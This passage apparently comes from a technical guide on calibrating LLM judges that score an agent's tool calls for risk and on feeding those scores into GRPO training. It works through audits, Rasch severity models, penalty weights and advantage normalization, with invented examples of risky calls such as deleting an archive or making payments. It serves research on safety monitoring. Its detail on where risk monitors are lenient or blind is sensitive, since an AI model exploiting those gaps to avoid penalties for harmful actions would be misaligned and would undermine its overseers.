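The repair can't separate the 120 harmful calls at rating 2 from the 180 harmless ones. All 300 now get a penalty of 0.40, so an agent that needs many harmless calls of this kind may learn to avoid them. If the judge's token probabilities are available, the expected rating may help separate the two groups. The type of tool may also help. Suppose 100 of the calls rated 2 are payments, 80 of them harmful, and the other 200 are file operations, 40 of them harmful. Overall, 40% of the calls are still harmful, but the penalty should be 0.80 for payments and 0.20 for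 file operations.

Observed rates sometimes come out in the wrong order. If only 42 of the 120 calls rated 3 were harmful, the rate would be 0.35 at rating 3 and 0.40 at rating 2, and the agent would pay less for a call that the judge considers riskier. Isotonic regression removes such reversals. It picks the penalties q_1 to q_5 that stay closest to the observed rates o_k without ever decreasing:

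minimize Σ_k n_k (q_k − o_k)², subject to q_1 ≤ q_2 ≤ … ≤ q_5

where n_k is the number of calls at rating k. One can do this by hand, by merging neighbouring ratings that are out of order and repeating until none are left. Here ratings 2 and 3 merge, and both get (120 + 42) / (300 + 120) = 0.386. The price is that the penalty no longer distinguishes a 2 from a 3. A reversal this small may well be chance, since the standard error of the difference between the two rates is about 0.05, as large as the difference itself.

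A rating that the judge never gave in the audit has no observed rate. If that rating turns up in training, the developer has to set its penalty by hand, and the penalty should be at least as high as the one for the next lower rating.

### How many labels each rating needs

Dangerous calls are usually rare, so the highest ratings have the least data. These are the 95% confidence intervals (by Wilson's method) for the harm rates in the audit:

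| Rating | Calls | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| 2 | 300 | 0.40 | 0.35 to 0.46 |
| 3 | 120 | 0.50 | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.97 | 0.83 to 0.99 |

The interval at rating 2 excludes the assumed 0.25, so the leniency there is real. At rating 4 the interval includes the assumed 0.75, and the apparent leniency of 0.05 could be noise. The true intervals are wider if many calls come from the same tasks.

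A better design has the judge rate many more calls than people will label, then randomly selects the same number of calls from each rating for labeling. With 200 labels per rating, each interval extends at most about 7 percentage points to either side. Narrowing the interval at rating 2 to 3 points on either side would take about 1,000 labels at that rating alone.

Sampling calls by rating leaves the harm rate within each rating unbiased. Sampling them by whether they are harmful biases that rate, so the developer has to reweight results from a half-harmful test set like the one for comparing judges. If only 2% of the agent's calls are harmful in practice, a 40% harm rate at a given rating in that test set becomes 1.3% after reweighting.

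Labelling mistakes also distort the measured harm rate most at the lowest rating. If people mislabel 5% of calls at random, a true harm rate of 2% is measured as 6.8%, because most of the calls are harmless and 5% of those are labelled harmful. A developer who finds unexpected harm at rating 1 should have someone check those labels before raising the penalty.

Some calls have no clear label. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that a rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable still has to pick one if the form offers nothing else. Suppose that 90 of the 300 calls rated 2 are clearly harmful, 150 are clearly harmless, and 60 could go either way. If people label half of the unclear calls harmful, the harmful rate is 40%, as in the audit. The rate would be 30% if they labeled none of them harmful and 50% if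 they labeled all of them harmful, so the leniency at rating 2 could be anything from 0.05 to 0.25.

Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option. They tested how this affects the choice of a judge from five commercial models that rated the toxicity of online comments. The judge selected by the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected with unclear cases taken into account. Unclear cases probably cluster at the middle ratings, which would make leniency hardest to measure there.

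### Overall severity and thresholds

The audit reveals where the penalty is wrong but not why. A judge may give too many harmful calls a 2 because it is slow to give high ratings in general, or because it seldom takes the particular step from 2 to 3. The Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, separates the two. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a version in which the probability p_k that a rater gives answer k satisfies

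log(p_k / p_{k−1}) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

In their study of hate speech, θ is how hateful a comment is, δ is how much hatefulness a question requires, α is the rater's severity, and τ_k is the threshold between answers k − 1 and k. Severity here means reluctance to give a high rating, not the size of a harm, so a judge with a high α on a risk scale is lenient.

With a single question about risk, δ drops out. The table shows three invented judges rating a call of medium risk (θ = 0):

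| Judge | α | Thresholds | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Reluctant | 1 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Uneven | 0 | −2.5, 1.5, 0, 1 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The reluctant judge and the uneven judge both rate this call 2 most often. On a clearly dangerous call (θ = 3), the reluctant judge gives a 5 with probability 0.57 and the uneven judge with probability 0.87, compared with 0.81 for the reference judge. A single shift of α would correct the reluctant judge at every rating, but the uneven judge needs a separate correction for each one.

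The uneven judge's thresholds are out of order, since the threshold is 1.5 for the step from 2 to 3 and 0 for the step from 3 to 4. A 3 would be the most likely rating only if θ were both above 1.5 and below 0, which is impossible. Under the model, higher ratings still go to riskier calls on average, so the harm rates stay in order and isotonic regression would have nothing to fix. Disordered thresholds suggest that the scale has more levels than the judge can use and that the developer should merge some.

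The audit is still needed when using the Rasch model, because the model compares raters with each other or with a human scale, not with what the calls did. The model also needs several ratings of each call, from different raters or on different questions, to estimate θ.

### Nine models on hate speech

Sachdeva and Boudol applied the model to the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people answered ten questions about social media comments. The questions run from the comment's sentiment and respectfulness up to whether it dehumanizes a group, calls for violence or supports mass killing. Nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, answered the same questions. To compare severity, the researchers used 70 comments that each had more than 200 human annotations.

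All nine models flagged hatefulness more readily than the median person. Their α ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3. Under the equation above, these values multiply the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers by 1.2 and 3.6 respectively, compared with a rater whose α is zero. Across a larger group of 33 models, more capable ones flagged less readily, with a correlation of 0.52 between α and a general index of capability. That brings them closer to the median person but doesn't show that they are lenient. Capability accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in α.

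The average hides large differences between questions. On the overall question of whether a comment is hate speech, every model flagged more readily than its α predicted. On dehumanization, violence and genocide, the models generally flagged less readily than predicted. For example, one comment described violent actions against disabled people. About 88% of people and 88% of models agreed that it was violent, but 75% of people also considered it genocidal, compared with 11% of models. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models read the most severe questions more literally than people do and apply the general label more broadly.

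The thresholds were in order for sentiment, respect, humiliation and attack. The questions on insults and status each had one step out of order. For dehumanization, violence and genocide, the thresholds followed no clear order. The nine models still agreed well with each other on violence (0.758 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so checking agreement alone would not have revealed the problem.

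This is weaker evidence against language models than it first appears, partly because the researchers fitted one set of thresholds to all nine models together, which doesn't show how any single model uses the scale. The human answers had a similar problem, and the human scale merges the five levels of these three questions into two. Perhaps questions like "does this call for violence?" mostly have yes-or-no answers, whoever is rating. The human ratings of tool calls in *AgentBoundary* fit that idea, since annotators who disagreed nearly always differed by two or more levels.

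Question order also affected the ratings. The four least capable models flagged significantly less when the questions ran from genocide down to sentiment rather than the reverse. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of moving up to the next answer fell by nearly half. A risk prompt that asks about data exposure, reversibility and overall risk should therefore keep the same order in the audit and in training. The models' severity also varied with the group targeted. All nine flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. For a risk judge, the nearest equivalent check is to audit its ratings separately for each type of tool.

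### The two ends of the scale

Other studies find that models use the ends of the scale unevenly. In *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), 23 language models and 247 people in the UK rated 1,580 associations from model-written stories, such as between being a woman and having an administrative job. They rated from 1 to 5 how far each association reinforces a harmful stereotype. The models gave the top rating 1.7% of the time, compared with 5.2% for people, and mostly gave 4s instead. Both groups gave a 1 about 14% of the time.

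The models' average rating was about 0.11 points below the human average. If every missing 5 had become a 4, that would explain 0.035 points, or about a third of the difference, so most of the leniency lies elsewhere on the scale. People also disagreed with each other more than the models did, and noisier raters use the ends of a scale more often. But noise should have given people more 1s as well as more 5s, and they did not give more 1s.

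Individual models varied a great deal. Le Jeune and colleagues fitted a line that predicts each model's rating from the average human rating. The two lines below show different kinds of error:

| Average human rating | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 4.1 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is about 0.7 points too lenient throughout, and a uniform shift like this can cancel out when training compares attempts. GPT-5 nano is harsh on mild stereotypes and close to the human average on serious ones, which shrinks the difference between its ratings of the two. Noise in the human averages may explain part of this, since about eight people rated each association.

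Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found that models underused the lowest rating. Four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters graded how relevant passages were to search queries, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for perfectly relevant. Compared with human labels, the models graded 45% to 67% of passages too high and 5% to 12% too low. They rarely gave an irrelevant passage a 3 but often gave it a 1 or a 2. Their token probabilities did not help identify these errors. On one of the two test sets, after the grades were reduced to relevant or irrelevant, Gemma's average confidence was 98.9% when it wrongly judged a passage relevant and 98.7% when it correctly did so.

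The limits of the scale explain some of this. A passage that people labelled 0 can't receive a lower grade, so even random errors push its average up. Likewise, a risk judge that makes random errors will look harsh on the safest calls and lenient on the most dangerous ones. The models also seem to misuse the labels more than they misread the passages. They correctly chose the more relevant of two passages 85% to 93% of the time, excluding the 24% to 45% of pairs where their choice depended on the order of presentation.

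### When the error depends on the quality of the item

Essay grading shows most clearly how far judges can differ in overall severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges scored 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000, and 11 were harsher than the human reference. The average difference from that reference ranged from +30 points for Llama 3.3 70B to −189 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. All 12 judges still correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), because a constant shift does not change a correlation.

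The shift varied with the human score, though. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human reference and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Noise in the human scores alone can produce this pattern. An essay often lands in the top fifth partly because its grader was generous, so a second score will tend to be lower.

Sunkavalli therefore repeated the analysis on four sets of English essays, each scored by two trained people. He grouped the essays by one person's score and compared the judges' ratings with the other person's score, whose errors are independent of the grouping. The judges still compressed the scale on two sets, showed no clear effect on a third, and stretched the scale on the fourth. Where on the scale the same judges erred therefore depended on the task.

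The audit of tool calls avoids this problem because it groups the calls by the judge's rating. Noise in those ratings doesn't bias the audit, since the penalty will depend on the same noisy ratings. Grouping the calls by human label instead, and then checking where the judge's ratings were too low, would bring the problem back.

Sunkavalli also tested corrections on held-out essays. Without correction, the judges' root mean squared error was 191 points. Adding one constant per judge, estimated from 100 human-scored essays, reduced it to 160, and estimating the constant from 30 essays worked almost as well. Fitting a line reduced it to 154. Matching each judge's score distribution to the human one, percentile by percentile, only reduced it to 178, because a correction that flexible also fits the noise in 100 essays. Five separate harm rates could overfit in the same way, so Platt scaling is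 safer when some ratings are rare.

Repeated scoring made the results more stable but not more accurate, so averaging several ratings of a call would not remove a judge's leniency. Model updates also changed severity, and the one from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points. In simulated checks, rescoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study, but detecting the smallest took about 100 essays. If the judge's version changes during a training run, the audit of the old version no longer applies.

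### What carries over to tool calls

There is good evidence that language models use particular ratings unevenly, but not consistently at one place on the scale or in one direction. The evidence also doesn't establish that they are lenient in general. Compared with people, they flagged hate speech more readily and were mostly harsher on essays, but they were slightly more lenient on stereotypes and more generous about relevance.

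*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* adds little on this point. Its example of a judge that answers only 3, 4 or 5 on a five-level scale is hypothetical, and its statistical model forces the thresholds into order, so it could not have detected disorder. The paper does report that, for nearly every task and model, the gap in estimated quality between the lowest-rated and highest-rated items was wider for the judge than for people. If a risk judge behaved like this, a call would have to be more extreme to get its top rating than to get a human's.

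None of these studies rated tool calls, and all of them measured leniency against human opinion rather than actual damage. *AgentBoundary* reports agreement figures for tool calls, but it counts ratings within one level as agreement, which would hide a judge that gave a 1 to every call that people rated 2. A developer can get better evidence from a simulated office, because the simulator records which files a call deleted and where the money went, so people can base many of their labels on the outcome.

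The direction of the error is hard to predict because a judge may be avoiding either certain numbers or unfavourable verdicts. The rare 5s for harmful stereotypes and the rare 0s for irrelevant passages fit a judge that avoids unfavourable verdicts, but the harsh essay grades and the readiness to flag hate speech don't. A developer can test a particular judge by having it rate the same calls twice, once with 5 as the most dangerous level and once with 5 as the safest. Suppose the judge gave too few 5s when 5 meant most dangerous. If dangerous calls are still rated too safe on the reversed scale, the judge is avoiding the verdict, and the description of the top level may need rewording. If harmless calls are now rated too risky instead, it is avoiding the number 5, and word labels may work better.

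## Turning a score into a penalty and tracing its gradient

The penalty with the clearest justification is the expected harm. If a call has a calibrated probability p of being harmful, and the harm would have severity C, the expected harm is pC. The developer expresses C in units of task reward, so C = 1 means that one harmful call cancels one finished task. In the formula R_task − λ · s, s is p and λ is C. An agent that maximizes this reward makes a risky call only if the call adds more than pC to the task reward.

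*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the same rule for classifiers: choose the answer with the lowest expected cost, even if another answer is more likely to be right. In its credit card example, refusing a fraudulent transaction is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a legitimate transaction earns 2% of its amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 transaction once the probability of fraud exceeds 3.8%.

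The same calculation applies to the office agent's payments, where C can be the amount at stake. The $50,000 transfer with a 10% chance of being unauthorized has an expected cost of $5,000, far more than that of a 90% chance of losing ten minutes of work.

Elkan also warns that all costs must be measured from the same baseline. A well-known credit dataset assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although refusing leaves the bank's money unchanged in both cases. Penalizing an agent in the office for doing nothing is an equivalent mistake, because the agent already forgoes the task reward and the penalty counts that loss twice.

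Overconfidence distorts the trade between risk and reward at both ends of the scale. Take the guard from the temperature-scaling example, assume that its probabilities are right only at T = 4, and let C = 1:

- A call with a logit of −6 has a raw probability of 0.002 and a true one of 0.18. If the call adds 0.1 to the task reward, the agent makes it and loses 0.08 on average.
- A call with a logit of 1.6 has a raw probability of 0.83 and a true one of 0.60. If the call adds 0.7, the agent avoids it and forgoes an average gain of 0.1.

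Changing λ can't fix both, since the first call would need a λ above 70 and the second about 0.72. Elkan describes classifiers whose probabilities are too extreme but correctly ordered, and recommends finding a new decision threshold by experiment. That works for yes/no decisions, but a graded penalty has no threshold to move, so the developer has to correct the probabilities themselves. *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* notes that the usual corrections also ignore whether predicting too high is worse than predicting too low. For an agent, scores that are too low permit harm, and scores that are too high reduce the amount of work it finishes.

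### A cost for each severity level

A severity rating doesn't specify a penalty, so the developer has to choose one for each level. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) uses 0 for low-risk tools, 1 for medium and 4 for high. Low-risk tools only read, medium-risk tools make reversible changes, and high-risk tools take actions that are irreversible, are visible to outsiders or transfer something of value. Borderline tools get the higher level.

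The method involves no training. It decides which tools an agent can see by scoring each possible plan as its number of steps plus λ times its total risk. At the default λ = 2, a high-risk tool adds 8 to the score, as much as eight extra steps.

The steep rise from 1 to 4 is meant to prevent plans that use one irreversible action in place of a short chain of reversible ones. Iyer and Babu describe 4 as the smallest whole number that gives one high-risk step a larger penalty than two medium-risk steps combined, but 3 would already do that. They report the same results with 3 or 5 if λ changes to compensate. But changing λ also rescales the penalty for medium-risk tools, so the ratio between the levels still has to be chosen separately.

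*Recursive Governance* (2026) uses different ratios, with tool weights of 0.5 for reading internal data, 1 for reading external data, 2.5 for reversible changes and 5 for irreversible ones. An irreversible action therefore has twice the weight of a reversible one, rather than four times. If a developer summed these weights over an agent's calls, ten internal lookups would add the same penalty as one wire transfer. The paper identifies the same problem in agents with many harmless tools and replaces the plain sum with a bounded score.

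*Can Jev be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), which uses Jev to guide agents in simple games, assigns five ordered levels the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. It counts an answer of "unknown" as 0. A risk penalty that followed this convention would not penalize any call that the judge can't assess.

If the judge gives a probability for each level, the penalty is the expected cost:

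E[cost] = Σ_k P(level k) · C_k

The choice of costs can reverse the order of two calls, even if the judge's output stays the same:

| Call | P(low) | P(medium) | P(high) | Cost with 0, 1, 2 | Cost with 0, 1, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty the recycle bin | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Move a shared folder | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

An audit of harm rates doesn't settle this choice, because the developer still has to decide how bad each kind of harm is.

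### From the penalty to the gradient

Let θ be the agent's parameters, τ one complete attempt, and P_θ(τ) the probability of that attempt. Training tries to increase the average reward

J(θ) = Σ_τ P_θ(τ) · [R_task(τ) − λ s(τ)]

The gradient of J is the direction in which a small change to θ increases it fastest. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it for rewards in general, and the derivation works the same way with a penalty:

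1. The rewards and scores of a given attempt don't depend on θ, so the gradient acts only on P_θ(τ).
2. Since ∇P_θ(τ) = P_θ(τ) · ∇log P_θ(τ), the sum becomes an average over attempts that the agent actually makes:

   ∇J = E[(R_task(τ) − λ s(τ)) · ∇log P_θ(τ)]

3. The log-probability of an attempt is the sum of the log-probabilities of the agent's own tokens, plus terms for the starting situation and the simulator's responses. Those other terms don't contain θ and drop out.

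The judge enters this formula only through the number s(τ). Training does not differentiate through the judge, so the score need not change smoothly with the call. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) states that policy gradients can be estimated even if the reward function is discontinuous. The developer can therefore use a rating that jumps from 2 to 3, or a hosted judge with hidden weights. The one exception is a judge that shares parameters with the agent, because step 1 then fails unless the developer treats the scores as fixed numbers.

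Subtracting the same constant b from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged. The extra term is b times the sum of ∇P_θ(τ) over all attempts, and since the probabilities always sum to 1, their gradients sum to 0. GRPO uses this freedom to subtract the group's average reward. With G attempts, rewards R_i and ψ_i = ∇log P_θ(τ_i), the resulting update can be rewritten as a sum over pairs:

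g = (1/G) Σ_i (R_i − R̄) ψ_i = (1/G²) Σ_{i<j} (R_i − R_j)(ψ_i − ψ_j)

Training on each pair of attempts moves the agent towards the better-rewarded one, in proportion to the difference in reward. If two attempts have the same task reward, the update depends only on the difference between their risk scores.

Each attempt is compared with a group average that includes its own score, which shrinks the update slightly. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for a group of G attempts, the margin is (G − 1)/G times what it would be if each attempt were compared with the average of the others. For eight attempts the factor is 7/8, which a slightly higher learning rate offsets.

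### The advantage, with and without division

Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards:

A_i = (R_i − R̄) / σ, where σ² = (1/G) Σ_j (R_j − R̄)²

The Dr. GRPO variant omits the division and uses A_i = R_i − R̄. In both versions, every token of an attempt gets the same advantage. If an office agent lists files and then deletes the archive, the penalty for the deletion also discourages listing files. Only other attempts that list files and end well offset this effect.

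For yes/no rewards, the normalized advantage depends only on how common each outcome is in the group. *SPPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) gives it as √((1 − q)/q) for a success and −√(q/(1 − q)) for a failure, where q is the share of successes. If a guard flags one of eight attempts, it gets −2.65. If the guard flags four, each gets −1. If it flags seven, each gets only −0.38, while the unflagged attempt gets +2.65. Normalization therefore penalizes a harmful attempt heavily when such attempts are rare and lightly when nearly every attempt is harmful.

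Without the division, advantages are smaller. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a reduction of nearly a factor of 3 for groups of eight with yes/no rewards. That figure applies when one reward differs from the other seven. Because the size of the advantages changes, a developer who switches between the versions may have to adjust the learning rate.

### One group of eight attempts

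In this invented example, the agent tries eight times to free disk space. Every attempt succeeds and contains one scored call, and λ = 1. A guard gives the calls probabilities from 0.02 to 0.95, which we assume are correct. The developer could use the probabilities directly, flag every call above 0.5, or have a prompted judge rate the calls from 1 to 5. The last three columns show the normalized advantages.

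| Attempt | Guard probability | Rating | R_i − R̄, from probability | A, from probability | A, from cut at 0.5 | A, from rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 1 | +0.286 | +0.88 | +0.58 | +0.94 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 1 | +0.276 | +0.84 | +0.58 | +0.94 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1 | +0.256 | +0.78 | +0.58 | +0.94 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 2 | +0.206 | +0.63 | +0.58 | −0.13 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 2 | +0.106 | +0.32 | +0.58 | −0.13 |
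| 6 | 0.40 | 2 | −0.094 | −0.29 | +0.58 | −0.13 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 2 | −0.394 | −1.20 | −1.73 | −0.13 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 4 | −0.644 | −1.97 | −1.73 | −2.29 |

The average probability is 0.306, with a standard deviation of 0.327. Dividing −0.644 by 0.327, for example, gives −1.97 for the last attempt. The average rating is 1.875, with a standard deviation of 0.927.

The probabilities distinguish all eight attempts. The cut at 0.5 treats the first six as equally good, so training reinforces the attempt with a 40% chance of harm as strongly as the one with a 2% chance. It also treats the attempts at 0.70 and 0.95 as equally bad. Lee and colleagues used the same cut for the yes/no reward in their chat training, with eight responses per prompt.

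The ratings lose different distinctions. They separate the 0.10 call from the 0.05 call, which hardly differ in risk, but treat 0.10 and 0.70 as the same. Attempt 7 therefore gets an advantage of −0.13 instead of −1.20, so training barely discourages it. Training discourages attempt 4 just as much, although that call is probably harmless. The four attempts rated 2 get a slightly negative advantage because the group's average rating is just below 2. In a riskier group, they would get a positive one.

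More distinctions are useful only if they are real. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* gives a simple model of this.

The 2026 paper treats a judge's score as the true score plus a random error, and estimates how often the error flips the sign of an advantage. For an attempt one standard deviation from the average of its group of eight, the chance of a flip is about 14% if true scores and errors have equal variance, and about 37% if the variance of the true scores is a tenth of the error variance.

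### Tied scores and tiny differences

If the judge rates all eight attempts 2, every reward equals the average and every advantage is 0. The penalty then contributes no gradient, even if all eight attempts deleted the archive. This is a zero-signal group, and a larger λ doesn't help because it multiplies a difference of zero.

When most calls look alike, a short rating scale makes it likely that all eight attempts in a group get the same rating. If each attempt independently gets rating k with probability q_k, all eight match with probability Σ_k q_k⁸. When 90% of attempts get a 2, at least 43% of groups are tied, and when 95% do, at least 66% are. Some training methods discard tied groups to save computation. A developer who does this should check for ties in the combined reward, because attempts with equal task rewards may still differ in risk.

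The opposite problem arises when scores are almost identical. Suppose seven attempts score 0.001 and one scores 0.002. The average is 0.001125, so the odd attempt is 0.000875 worse than average. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.000331, gives that attempt an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven +0.38. The advantages would be the same if seven attempts scored 0 and one scored 1, because the size of the gap cancels in the division.

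Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which also limits the effect slightly. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.0001, which gives the odd attempt −2.03. With a gap of 0.01, the odd attempt gets −2.57, so the constant barely limits the effect. Rounding to Jev's steps of 0.01 can therefore turn a negligible difference into either a tie or a nearly full-sized advantage.

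Li and colleagues explain why yes/no rewards avoid this problem. In a group of eight containing both zeros and ones, the standard deviation is between 0.354 and 0.535 (using the sample formula, which divides by 7). Normalization therefore changes the relative weight of such groups by a factor of at most 1.51. The standard deviation of graded rewards has no such lower limit. In one of their film recommendation experiments, training with a graded reward and group normalization diverged after about 850 steps, but it was stable once they controlled answer length.

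Amplifying small differences does the most damage when they are noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training agents, shows that the unavoidable noise in a normalized update is inversely proportional to the variance of the group's rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping the division improved both quality and diversity in a chat task with noisy, graded rewards. The division made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

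Without the division, the odd attempt in the example gets −0.0009, so it has almost no effect on training. The drawback of omitting the division is that a guard with overly compressed scores, such as scorer A from the first example, also produces almost no learning until the developer corrects it. Developers can instead divide by the standard deviation of a whole batch of tasks, which is not tiny just because one group's scores are close together.

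### Adding the task reward

When all attempts in a group have the same task reward, as assumed so far, normalization also cancels λ, apart from the small constant. Raising λ from 0.1 to 10 has almost no effect on these groups, because the margins and their standard deviation both grow a hundredfold.

Now suppose that four of the eight attempts finish the task and four do not, and that the developer adds the task reward before normalizing. If all eight have a rating of 2, the advantages are +1 for the finished attempts and −1 for the others. The group now provides a training signal, but that signal reflects only task completion, so if the finished attempts all deleted the archive, training reinforces the deletion.

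The same tiny difference in risk has a negligible effect when the task reward varies between attempts. Suppose the attempt scored 0.002 is one of the four that finished. Its advantage is 0.9985, compared with 1.0005 for the other three, because the standard deviation is now about 0.5 and comes almost entirely from the task reward.

The same mechanism can also leave an important risk difference with too little influence. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that the effective weight of a penalty in a mixed reward is λ · σ_s / σ_R, where σ_s is the standard deviation of the risk scores and σ_R that of the combined reward. The effective weight therefore varies from group to group, and changing λ also changes the effective weight of the task reward. *Two is better than one* (2026) likewise describes how, when a developer adds two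 rewards at their original scales, the one that varies more dominates.

One remedy is to normalize the task reward and the risk score separately, then add them with weights:

A_i = (R_task,i − mean) / σ_task − λ · (s_i − mean) / σ_s

*SafeDojo* does this for robots. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested separate normalization on tool calls, with one reward for calling the right tool with the right arguments and another for correct format. Over five training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, separate normalization scored higher on both than standard GRPO. GRPO without the division matched the gains in correctness, but its format reward failed to converge.

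With guard probabilities, however, separate normalization again amplifies small differences. In the group with scores of 0.001 and 0.002, at λ = 1, the attempt that scored 0.002 gets +1 for finishing and −2.65 for risk, a total of −1.65. An attempt that failed the task gets −1 for failing and +0.38 for risk, a total of −0.62. Training then discourages a finished and almost certainly harmless attempt more than a failed one, because the finished attempt's risk score is 0.001 higher.

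Girgis and colleagues avoided this problem because their costs are yes/no indicators of whether an attempt broke a rule. In a simple grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, separate normalization kept agents closer to the specified limits. Those results support the method for yes/no verdicts, but a developer who applies it to probabilities should set a minimum value for σ_s or use a batch-wide standard deviation.

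### Which scoring errors cancel

If a judge scores every attempt in a group 0.1 too high, the average also rises by 0.1, so the error cancels with or without the division. It doesn't fully cancel when it differs between attempts. An attempt in which the agent does nothing has no calls to score, so it doesn't share the error. If the penalty sums scores over calls, an attempt with ten calls has ten times the error of an attempt with one.

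A consistent error may not shift every rating equally, because a rating can't move past the end of the scale. Suppose a judge tends to rate one level too low. In the eight-attempt example, the four 2s become 1s and the 4 becomes a 3, but the three 1s can't go lower. The ratings then no longer distinguish the three safest attempts from the next four.

Leniency at one rating doesn't cancel. Attempt 7 has a 70% chance of harm, and a better judge might have rated it 4. The table compares the advantages:

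| Attempts | A, with attempt 7 rated 2 | A, with attempt 7 rated 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | +0.94 | +0.96 |
| 4 to 6 | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| 7 | −0.13 | −1.61 |
| 8 | −2.29 | −1.61 |

With the lenient rating, training barely discourages attempt 7. The group's average rating also falls from 2.125 to 1.875, which moves the rewards for attempts 4 to 6 from slightly above average to slightly below. Training therefore discourages these three safer attempts as much as attempt 7, whose risk the judge underrated.

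Recalibration changes the gradient whenever it bends the scale, even if it preserves the ranking. A straight-line correction, such as replacing every score s with 0.1 + 0.8s, has no effect on normalized advantages in a group with equal task rewards. Replacing the ratings with harm rates is different, because the steps between ratings become uneven. With the rates from the audit of 1,000 calls, a 1 becomes 0.02, a 2 becomes 0.40 and a 4 becomes 0.80:

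| Rating | A, from rating | A, from harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.94 | +1.12 |
| 2 | −0.13 | −0.36 |
| 4 | −2.29 | −1.92 |

Using the harm rates nearly triples the pressure against calls rated 2 and slightly reduces it for the call rated 4. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling also change probabilities nonlinearly, so they affect training even though they leave AUROC unchanged. For the same reason, training with two judges that have identical AUROCs can produce different agents.

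### Where the absolute level matters

When the task reward varies within a group, the size of the risk scores determines which risks the agent learns to take to finish a task. Suppose four attempts finish the task by deleting the archive, each with a risk score of 0.8, and four do nothing. At λ = 2, the deletion earns −0.6 and doing nothing earns 0, so the normalized advantages are −1 and +1. If a more lenient judge halves all the scores, their ranking stays the same, but the deletion now earns 0.2 and the advantages swap signs.

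Limits on average risk also depend on the absolute level. In constrained training, the developer sets a limit d and lets λ rise while the average risk score exceeds it:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (average s − d))

Here η sets how fast λ changes. A uniform error in the scores cancels in the advantages but still affects this update. If the limit is 0.01 and the judge gives every attempt at least 0.03, including harmless ones, λ never stops rising. In Girgis and colleagues' version, the weights of the task reward and the constraints sum to 1, so a limit that the scores can't meet drives the task reward's weight towards 0. If the scores are too low by the same amount, λ can fall while the agent exceeds the limit. For this update alone, the scores only need to be right on average over the batch.

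*CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a fixed threshold because standard GRPO can reinforce a failed attempt for being less bad than the rest. Suppose all eight attempts finish the task in a dangerous way, one with a harm probability of 0.70 and seven with 0.95. At λ = 1, the first attempt's reward is 0.30 and the others each receive 0.05, so GRPO gives the first a normalized advantage of +2.65 for an action that is probably harmful.

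CoRPO never lets the baseline fall below a minimum acceptable reward:

A_i = R_i − max(R_min, R̄)

With R_min = 0.5, the attempts get advantages of −0.20 and −0.45, so training discourages all eight. But if the judge scores every call 0.25 too low, the rewards rise to 0.55 and 0.30, and the first attempt's advantage becomes positive again, at +0.05. Garg and colleagues tested the method on models that check mathematics and code, where it generalized better than GRPO to other kinds of problems. They leave the choice of threshold open because the method is intended for uncalibrated scores.

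Liu and colleagues describe a stricter use of a threshold, in which one reward counts only if another reaches a set level. In the office, the agent could receive the task reward only if the risk score stays below 0.5. The agent could then no longer offset a high risk score by doing the task well. But a call scored 0.49 would keep the whole task reward and one scored 0.51 would lose it, so the guard's calibration would matter most near 0.5.

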